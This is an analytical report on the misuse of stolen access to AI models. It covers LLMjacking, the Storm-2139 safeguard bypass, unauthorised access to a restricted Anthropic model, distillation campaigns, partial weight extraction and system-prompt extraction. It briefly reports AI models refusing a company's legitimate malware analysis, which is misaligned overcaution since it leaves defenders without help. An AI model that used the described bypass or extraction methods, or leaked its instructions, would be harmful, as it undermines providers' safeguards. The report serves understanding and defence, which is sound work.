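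The best evidence of what people typed comes from a 2024 experiment in which the security company Permiso deliberately exposed one of its own cloud keys and recorded how it was used. In two days, Permiso logged more than 75,000 successful requests. Almost all were sexual roleplay, and some involved child sexual abuse. The requests seemed to come through a single roleplay service that had picked up the key, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all stolen access goes to this use.

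In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in a federal court in Virginia against ten unnamed members of a group it calls Storm-2139. It accused them of using customers' stolen keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service, and of reselling that access with software for making images the service was supposed to refuse, including fake sexual images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on.

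In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States and was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities. By then, the lawsuit had disrupted the service but had not led to any convictions. The Storm-2139 case shows that safeguards don't always stay in place when somebody steals a token. The group's customers could make some of the forbidden images even though the weights never left Microsoft's servers.

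### Use in break-ins

There is much less evidence that attackers use stolen access to break into other organisations. The most often mentioned case is Clark's, from June 2026, in which Sysdig watched somebody run an automated hacking tool that relied on an AI model to make its decisions. The tool used the model to identify the software on a target, match it to known flaws, write test attacks and pick out any passwords. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours. The developer kept adding stages while Sysdig watched, then came back two days later with a more complete version.

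However, the model was on a server that its owner had connected to the internet without a login, so nobody had to steal a token. The server used Ollama, a program for running models on your own computer, and researchers have counted about 175,000 Ollama servers exposed in the same way. People mostly use Ollama to run open-weight models, which the tool's developer could have downloaded for free. By using the open server, the developer avoided paying for computing power but probably didn't get a better model.

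The tool also had no known victims. Every target was on a private network, and some seem to have belonged to a training site for security testers. Clark says that the developer's intention is unclear and that the tool could have a legitimate use. Morin later told IT Brew that Sysdig had not seen anyone use it against a third party.

Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes an attack that went further. Zenity set up open AI servers as bait, saw a user direct one against a real target, and blocked the attempt before it could finish. This again involved an open server, not a stolen token. Both cases are evidence that people will use somebody else's AI for hacking if it is free, but they are weak evidence of what an attacker gains from a stolen key to a leading commercial model.

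Google reported that one intruder used a victim's cloud account to host AI agents, and installed a hidden program that used an AI model to turn instructions into commands, which it then ran. Google also described PromptSpy, an Android spying program that uses Gemini to operate the victim's phone. Its operators can send it a new Gemini key if Google disables the old one. Google didn't say whether those keys were stolen or came from accounts the attackers had opened themselves.

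The clearest example of an attacker using stolen access against its owner comes from a Google report of September 2026. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* gives the details in Japanese. An intruder got into a company's cloud account using a GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder switched on Google's AI service there and set up a system that searched the company's data and passed the results to a model. The intruder also asked for a higher limit on specialised AI chips and ran large machines. The company paid for both the AI system and the machines.

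Some spies seem to prefer stealing computing power to stealing access tokens. Techzine reports that a China-linked group that Google calls UNC6508 ran open-weight models on hacked computers to avoid the monitoring on commercial services. The group gave up the better commercial models, but the secrecy may be worth it when the best open models are only months behind.

### What a thief gains over an ordinary customer

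Most models that people reach with stolen tokens are available to anyone with a payment card. Measuring the uplift from a stolen token therefore requires comparing the thief with someone who opens an account, perhaps under a false name.

The thief's most obvious gain is the money saved on using the model. Somebody with occasional questions saves no more than the price of a subscription, or $200 a month for the more expensive plans, but someone who wants to attack thousands of targets saves far more. AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 each with a Claude model. At that price, the Mexican company's bill would pay for about 970 attacks, and a stolen account that ran up $1 million before anyone closed it would pay for nearly 12,000, although the provider's safeguards would block some. Few criminals could spend $1 million of their own money on this.

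Stealing an account also lets a thief act under the customer's identity. In April 2026, Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for a government document and a live selfie. An existing customer's token may let a thief avoid that check, and any investigation starts with the victim. Attackers can get much of this advantage without stealing from a customer. Google found that state-linked Chinese groups had turned to software that pools many accounts, and one had tried a program for opening premium accounts in bulk. If governments' hackers find it worthwhile to open accounts this way, identity checks can't yet be much of an obstacle. Stricter checks would make false accounts harder to open, which would make real accounts more valuable to thieves.

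It is less clear how much a customer's good history helps. A company that has paid its bills for years probably has higher limits than a new customer, and a sudden rise in its use may look like growth. Business accounts sell for more than private ones, which suggests that criminals value something about them. But a stolen account has a rightful owner who may notice. One seller told Okta that an account opened for the buyer was better than a hacked one because it was less likely to be closed. (Okta found that this seller had a history of cheating customers, but the argument makes sense.)

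A company's stolen token may give an intruder access to its stored conversations, its files and the tools it has connected to the model, which the intruder couldn't get by opening a new account. In the case ITmedia describes, these were a large part of what the intruder was after. Session tokens can also contain personal information. Okta looked at 44,791 tokens of one common type, for websites of all kinds, and found readable names, phone numbers or email addresses in 17.7% of them. A fraudster can still use that information after the token has expired.

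These advantages don't give the thief a more capable model than ordinary customers can pay to use. A stolen token does that only when it gives access to a model the provider won't sell to the public, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

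## Stolen access to restricted models

A provider can restrict a model by withholding it from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or by selling it to everyone but blocking certain kinds of work for customers it hasn't vetted. In either case, a stolen login can give the thief access to a model or capability that the provider doesn't offer to the public.

### What vetting unlocks

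Anthropic blocks most cybersecurity work on the models it sells to the public, because the skills that help a company find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access with fewer blocks, which vetted security workers can apply for.

Anthropic tested what each tier allows by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the model attempted each challenge five times, for a total of 50 trials per tier. The user limits in the table come from the programme's rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

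| Access | Who can get it | Approved users | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Anyone | No limit | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do defensive work | No default limit | 46 | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised test attacks | Up to 75 | 0 | 34 (68%) |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | Tested with no safeguards | 67.6% |

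The last row comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), which uses the model's score without safeguards as the result for Specialized Access. That score is nearly the same as the Red Team score, so in this test a thief with a stolen Red Team login would have got about as much out of Opus 5.5 as a thief with its weights.

In practice the login would still be less useful. Anthropic blocks some actions in real time even for red teams, such as deploying ransomware, and it can read the logs and close the account. Anthropic also ran the test itself and used only ten challenges. The test may understate the value of a stolen Defense Access login, since that tier lets users analyse malware and check whether a suspected flaw is real. An attacker would find both useful even if the model refused to carry out the attack.

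### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and gave about 40 more organisations access. It withheld the model from everyone else because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks.

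Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked not to be named, and the group also gave it screenshots and a live demonstration.

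One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, but the group still had to find out where the model was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, explains that the group guessed the location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models.

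The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, the program to which TeamPCP had added credential-stealing code. Tom's Hardware reports that a different group, Lapsus$, used the LiteLLM compromise to get into Mercor and allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data. None of these hackers seem to have been looking for Mythos. Knowing how Anthropic names its models helped outsiders find Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous to sell, although a naming pattern would look harmless on almost any list of secrets.

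Anthropic responded that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Jungco (2026) reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the investigation was still open on 22 April, and it was unclear which vendor was involved.

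In its statement, Anthropic acknowledged a claim about a vendor's environment but did not say whether the claim was true. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model around the time of Bloomberg's report. The evidence for when the access began, how the group got it and what kinds of requests it made comes mostly from what the group told Bloomberg and the documents it chose to show.

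The reports also differ on how the group got in. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the contractor's credentials along with the Mercor data. Tom's Hardware describes a worker who broke into the protected environment and then let colleagues in. The Next Web mentions a guessed web address but not Mercor. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a company can cancel a shared login in minutes but has to rebuild an environment that lets any contractor reach any model whose address they can guess.

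Tom's Hardware adds that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models. Anthropic's statement doesn't rule this out, since the same vendor might have had access to several of them.

*Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) puts the break-in in February, on the day of the model's debut, but the debut was in April. The February date is probably a mistake, which may have arisen because Anthropic was already using the model internally by late that month.

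### No known victims

None of these reports describes an attack by the group. Its members said they were curious, and they reportedly asked the model to do simple tasks like building websites. According to Tom's Hardware, they kept to such tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. If so, Anthropic's monitoring may have discouraged misuse even though it didn't end their access.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. If the group's account is right, the revocation time was at least 14 days, enough time for about 67 break-ins at the rate in the earlier hypothetical example. A criminal group working at that rate would probably have lost access much sooner than a few people building websites.

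The group's restraint is weak evidence of how other intruders would behave. People who demonstrate their access to a journalist don't expect to keep it for long, whereas a spy agency would try to keep its access secret. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He had no direct evidence, but he reasoned that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

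An attack that Mythos had helped with would also be hard to recognise. An attacker could use the model to find a flaw in a copy of some widely used program, then exploit it on somebody else's server weeks later without the model. The victim would see an ordinary break-in through an unknown flaw. The best evidence of the model's involvement would be the provider's logs, which outsiders can't check.

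### How much the model adds

An intruder on 7 April could instead have used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with an ordinary account. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares the two models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

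Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The averages may understate the practical difference between the models, because an attacker who wants control of a whole network gains little by stopping halfway.

The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The first version had never finished Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic also gave the newer version to its partners. Someone with a partner's login might therefore have received a better model automatically,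 whereas stolen weights don't improve unless the thief improves them.

All of these results come from tests that were easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from the first round that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

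Mythos Preview's advantage over public models also shrank quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had launched by June 2026, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. The open model Kimi K3 has since completed an attack of this kind too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Tom's Hardware notes that older models can find many of the same flaws as Mythos, though more slowly.

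However, two models with the same test score aren't equally useful to an attacker if one provider blocks the attacker's requests. A public model may refuse an ordinary customer's request to attack a network but accept the same request from a vetted customer. This difference has become more important since April. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a way of making the Mythos model broadly available while blocking hacking-related work. A stolen vetted login is now useful more because it lets the thief use a familiar model for hacking than because it gives access to a secret one.

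### What a million dollars would buy

The victim in Google and Mandiant's most expensive case received a bill of nearly $1 million. If a thief could spend that much on a restricted model at $100 per search, they could run about 10,000 searches for unknown flaws across 100 widely used programs. The $100 price is plausible because AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 each with public Claude models, but a restricted model could well cost more.

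Ten thousand searches would find fewer than 10,000 flaws. In an example with invented numbers, each program contains five flaws the model can find, and one search in ten finds one of them at random. Each search of a program then has a 2% chance of finding a given flaw in it, and *n* searches have a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of finding that flaw at least once.

| Stolen budget | Searches | Searches per program | Findings, including repeats | Different flaws found |
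|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 91 |
| $1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 434 |

More than half of the million-dollar findings are repeats, and the thief must also work out which of the remaining flaws are useful. If one in ten can support a serious attack, the thief has 43. Defenders may be searching the same programs with the same model, and if they fix half of those 43 first, about 22 are left.

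Twenty-two working zero-days would still be a disaster, since each could let an attacker into thousands of servers. The number of searches and the amount spent on them are poor measures of the harm. The first $100,000 of searching turns up about a fifth of the flaws that $1 million does, so a careful thief can do a lot of damage at a tenth of the cost.

A large bill would also stand out less at some restricted-model customers than at most companies. The Next Web reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, which would be about $2 million each if divided equally among the roughly 50 organisations that first had access. A thief who spent $10,000 or even $100,000 through one of those accounts might look like a security researcher using the model heavily.

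### More defenders, more logins to steal

In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to CyberScoop, which brought the total to roughly 200. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, notes that each had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and moved existing members to Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks, for the models they already used.

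OpenAI also gives vetted defenders wider access. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it planned to extend this access, with less restrictive cyber safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak.

There is a strong case for giving more defenders access. Glasswing partners have found tens of thousands of flaws, but Anthropic (2026) said in October that this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company started a separate programme to bring its models to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives AI companies a say in which defenders can use the best tools. Defenders who are left out may face attackers who have stolen access to the same tools.

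Each new user also adds a login that a thief can steal. If every user has the same chance *p* of losing a login in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft among *n* users is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, a figure invented for illustration, the chance would be 2.5% for a team of 25 and 7.2% for a team of 75. If all 200 Glasswing organisations had 25 users each, it would be over 99%. Real thefts aren't independent, since one compromised tool like LiteLLM can expose many companies at once, but with thousands of users we should probably expect some thefts every year.

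A provider therefore has to limit what someone can do with each stolen login. Anthropic does this partly by putting most users in Defense Access, where its safeguards stopped 46 of 50 trials, and capping the number of users in the tiers where those safeguards stopped few or none. Organisations can't share their Red Team Access with outside testers. The testing firm has to apply for its own access, which should make the kind of contractor access behind the April case less likely.

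The programme also limits how long some stolen credentials last. Organisations with Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys at all. Customers with Red Team or Specialized Access on Anthropic's developer platform must already keep API keys turned off. Under the seven-day rule, a thief who copied a key on its first day could use it for up to 168 hours, seven times as long as the token in the invented example. Anthropic also requires most customers to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse.

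These rules work less well for individuals. Independent researchers can get Defense Access, which includes the Mythos models, through an ordinary paid subscription. They must prove their identity when they apply, but that doesn't stop someone from stealing a logged-in session, as infostealer malware did from some Claude users in 2026. At small companies on a Team plan, approval covers every user, so a thief could get in through the account of a marketing employee who has never used Defense Access.

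The defenders who need the most help may also be the worst at protecting their logins. A water company with two IT staff probably gains more from a restricted model than a large bank does, because it has more unfixed flaws and fewer people to find them. It is also less likely to notice an intruder using its account. If the model's provider sets strict security requirements, it excludes such companies, but if it loosens them to let these companies in, their accounts become easy targets.

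Anthropic gives some of these customers the model's results without access to the model. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Neither the customer nor a thief who steals the customer's login can ask Mythos to write an attack. But the thief could still read the list, which describes flaws the customer may not have fixed yet.

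## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Cancelling a stolen login stops new requests, but the thief keeps every answer already collected. A list of unfixed flaws is useful as it stands, and thousands of ordinary answers can be used to train another model. This is called distillation, and the owner of the original model cannot revoke the new model.

### How distillation works

The model that gives the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Someone distilling a model without permission collects a large set of questions, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. If a computer can check the answers, as with programming problems, they throw away the wrong ones. They then train the student on the answers they kept.

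During training, the student reads a question and the start of the teacher's answer, and gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The training software changes the student's weights to make the fragment that the teacher actually wrote more likely. It tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

**loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)**

Here p₁ is the probability the student gave to the first fragment of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A fragment the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave a 50% chance adds 0.7.

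The student can learn only from what the teacher writes down. It picks up tone and format easily because they appear in every answer. It learns facts poorly because it sees only those that happen to come up. It learns a skill well if the answers show the work, as a step-by-step proof or a recorded debugging session does. Distillers therefore want reasoning traces, the long working notes that many models write before answering, and providers try to keep them hidden for the same reason.

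### From copied style to copied skill

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), the best-known early study, found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers mostly learned its style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion weights, and human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the training closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover well. The models wrote confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong. Training on one narrow kind of question worked better, and so did starting with a larger open model.

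Results from 2025 are quite different, probably because the students were stronger and could learn from reasoning traces. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model into an open model of 32 billion weights, using about 800,000 examples. The student scored 72.6% on a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for the teacher. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without a teacher's answers, scored 47%.

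Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used far fewer examples in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model's score on the same competition rose from 26.7% to 50%. A thousand solutions can't contain much new mathematics, so the model probably already knew most of the mathematics it needed and learned to work through problems more carefully. If so, distillation helps most when the model being trained is already capable.

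Copying also works for agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks. In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights on about 5,000 recordings of an AI agent fixing software bugs. The agent ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained model fixed 40.2% of the bugs in a standard test. Anthropic had reported 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same test, though with different software around it.

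A thief could collect this much material before most victims noticed. The thief in Google's Jet Night case made about 17 calls per second with stolen access. At that rate, collecting 1,000 answers would take about a minute, and collecting the 5,000 agent recordings would take just over three hours if each took 40 calls. A thief would still need answers that included the model's reasoning, and a provider may not return that reasoning.

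All three students are small by current standards, and none of the studies tested whether a student could learn to find and exploit new flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation greatly improved coding, reasoning and agent work with fewer exchanges (requests and their answers) than Chinese labs had collected. Anthropic also says a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It gives no data for either claim. The second is plausible because an agent that attacks a network needs many of the same skills as one that fixes bugs, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. If it is true, blocking questions about hacking won't fully prevent a student from getting better at hacking.

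### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, it accused seven companies. The table combines the February counts from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) with the later ones from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

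| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

The other two companies in the September report are Xiaomi and SenseTime.

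According to the February report, all three campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and agent work. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can then train a student model by trial and error, rewarding answers that Claude grades highly, so the student doesn't have to imitate Claude's own writing. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved almost half its requests to it within 24 hours.

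The companies mostly reached Claude through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In September, Anthropic added that resellers also use stolen API keys, and that some save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI labs. A company whose key is stolen may be paying for an AI lab's training data, even if neither the thief nor the reseller planned it.

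Some labs also used their own customers' requests. Infobae reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. This gave Moonshot realistic questions along with good answers. Anthropic says the conversations DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed into Claude included names, email addresses and company data.

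Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story in Internazionale. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations. TechRadar quotes the embassy's statement that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights."

Anthropic competes with all these companies, and in its February report it uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It has not published the logs, so outsiders can't check who sent the requests. But it says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that other companies saw some of the same actors on their services. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint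 about DeepSeek to a congressional committee.

It is much harder to tell how much the campaigns improved anyone's models. The February report counts 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil its own model in 2025, but the 1,000 examples in the *s1* study were enough to improve a model. Some of the exchanges may not have been for training. Infobae reports that Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal training systems, which is ordinary programming work, even if it broke Anthropic's rules.

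The counts also depend on when Anthropic made them. In June, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, or about 640,000 a day, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The September figure is about 1.6 million a day. Alibaba may have sped up, or Anthropic may have found accounts it had missed.

The US government makes stronger claims than the numbers support. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said distillation let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further in a joint advisory, saying that distillation campaigns "form the core" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, according to CyberScoop.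 A provider can see from its logs which answers a lab collected, but measuring how much the lab relied on them would require comparing its models with versions trained without them.

### The OpenCode breach

On the night of 16 October 2026, attackers got into an old system that OpenCode, which makes a popular AI coding agent, was already shutting down. The system belonged to OpenCode Console, a service that lets teams share access to AI models. Console stores a team's API keys for providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the attackers could get keys for several providers from one place.

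OpenCode emailed the affected users the next day and said they made up 1.4% of Console users. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that OpenCode's chief executive had claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that figure is for OpenCode as a whole, so we can't use it to work out how many people lost keys. Users reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and in several cases more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they thought the attackers had taken. OpenAI returned its customers' lost credit.

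OpenCode described the breach as "related to" a large-scale distillation attack but didn't explain how it knew. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought "distillation" was an odd word for a cyberattack that stole API keys and said it wasn't clear why the volume of requests was so high or what it had to do with training a model. Experts cited by UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users* noted that nobody had proved the attackers used the keys for distillation.

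A reseller could have run up the same bills by selling access to ordinary customers, and might have sold their conversations to a lab afterwards. The requests would be better evidence than the bills. Anthropic says distillers send many variations of the same prompt, concentrated on a few valuable skills, so the three providers could probably tell from their logs whether the attackers were distilling. OpenCode hasn't said how the attackers got in, how it stored the keys or how much the attackers used them in total.

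The company had trouble investigating the attack because the AI models it was using for defence refused to analyse malicious code. This improved after the company got access to Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

### Recovering part of the weights

Someone who distils a model never learns its weights, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider could sometimes work out a few of them. In its final step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a table of weights to score every possible next fragment of text. In OpenAI's small model Ada, that list had 1,024 numbers, so each set of roughly 50,000 scores was a mixture of the same 1,024 patterns. By collecting enough sets of scores, the researchers could count the patterns and recover the table, apart from some ambiguity about how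 its numbers were arranged. They did this for Ada and a second small model, Babbage, for under $20, and estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT.

This falls far short of stealing a model. In a model with GPT-3's published dimensions, the final table has about 618 million of the 175 billion weights, or 0.35%. The method doesn't recover the earlier layers, which do nearly all the processing, so an attacker can't run the model. It also relied on detailed information about the scores, which OpenAI and Google restricted after the researchers warned them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services* that a provider's interface determines how much an attacker can observe, from plain text to the probabilities behind it. Providers can withhold the probabilities without bothering most customers, but they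 still have to return answers.

### How close a copy can get

A student model trained on collected answers has some of the advantages of stolen weights. Its owner can run it in private, change it and pass it on, and nobody can cut off access to it. In the invented example of a criminal group, the group could expect ten break-ins with an open model and 30 more with stolen weights. If distillation doubled the open model's chance of success per attempt, the group could expect ten more break-ins than with the original open model.

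Real copies still seem to be well behind on the hardest tasks. In the test with known Chrome flaws, Moonshot's Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so about half the time. But some of the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot may have come too late to help Kimi K3. Claude's safeguards may also have kept the most useful hacking answers out of the collected exchanges.

Distillers need to be able to query a model to copy it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. According to Infobae, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, a more widely available model, but found its defences too difficult to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Someone with a stolen login for a restricted model could collect answers that distillers otherwise couldn't get. Stealing the weights would make collecting answers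 unnecessary, because the thief would have the model itself.

Most criminals have little reason to distil a model themselves. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi all publish open-weight models, so any abilities they copy from Claude may end up in a model that anyone can download for free.

Anthropic said in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". The filters, logs and account checks on Anthropic's servers do not transfer, but a student model can learn refusals if they are among the answers it trains on. Gudibande and colleagues found that students trained on ChatGPT's answers also picked up some of its caution and produced less toxic text. A distiller who wants a more obedient model can delete the refusals from the training data.

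The company that trains the student can add its own safeguards, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, though such safeguards may reflect different priorities. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards it added.

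## Leaked prompts and agent software

The instructions and software around a model are easier to steal than the model's abilities, which someone distilling it has to reconstruct from thousands of answers, because the instructions and software already exist as text files. People often use "internal prompts" to mean any of this text, including the system prompt, the scaffold, the rules and tests behind the safeguards, and the requests that customers have sent. Some of these are much more useful to an attacker than others.

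### System prompts

Outsiders can often find out roughly what is in a system prompt by questioning the model. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent question 41 commercial models in January 2026 and claimed success with all of them. They couldn't see most of the real prompts, so they counted a success when a model's answers to different questions agreed. The agent recovered the prompt word for word from only one model, xAI's Grok. It recovered a detailed paraphrase from 29% of the models, and from 68% it got little more than the model's name and a general promise to be helpful and harmless.

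Some of those vague answers may not describe a system prompt. The agent reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many AI companies, and a model used this way may have no system prompt unless the customer adds one. When asked about its instructions, such a model may consistently describe how its developer trained it instead. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one. Agreement between answers is therefore weak evidence that they are true.

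The tests with known prompts are more convincing. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the agent's version scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Google and OpenAI publish the code of their coding assistants, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, including the prompts. The agent's versions scored 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, gave out about 5,000 words of its instructions when asked for them.

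Telling a model to keep its prompt secret did little to prevent extraction. When Zheng and colleagues supplied their own prompts to four leading models, this instruction lowered the average similarity between the extracted and original prompts only from 0.72 to 0.68. Adding a long description of known attacks lowered it to 0.59. These scores are hard to translate into harm because two unrelated system prompts would also resemble each other to some extent.

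Some companies publish their system prompts, including Anthropic for its Claude apps and xAI for Grok. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security.

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but it can't easily replace a method that thousands of soldiers have learned. A system prompt is more like the method than the key, because everyone who uses the product can question a model whose input includes the prompt.

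OWASP's advice assumes that the prompt contains no secrets, but developers sometimes put a password or an API key in it, and anyone who extracts the prompt can then use that credential. Internal addresses in a prompt can also help an intruder. The group that reached Claude Mythos Preview had to guess where the model was, which would have been unnecessary with a list of addresses.

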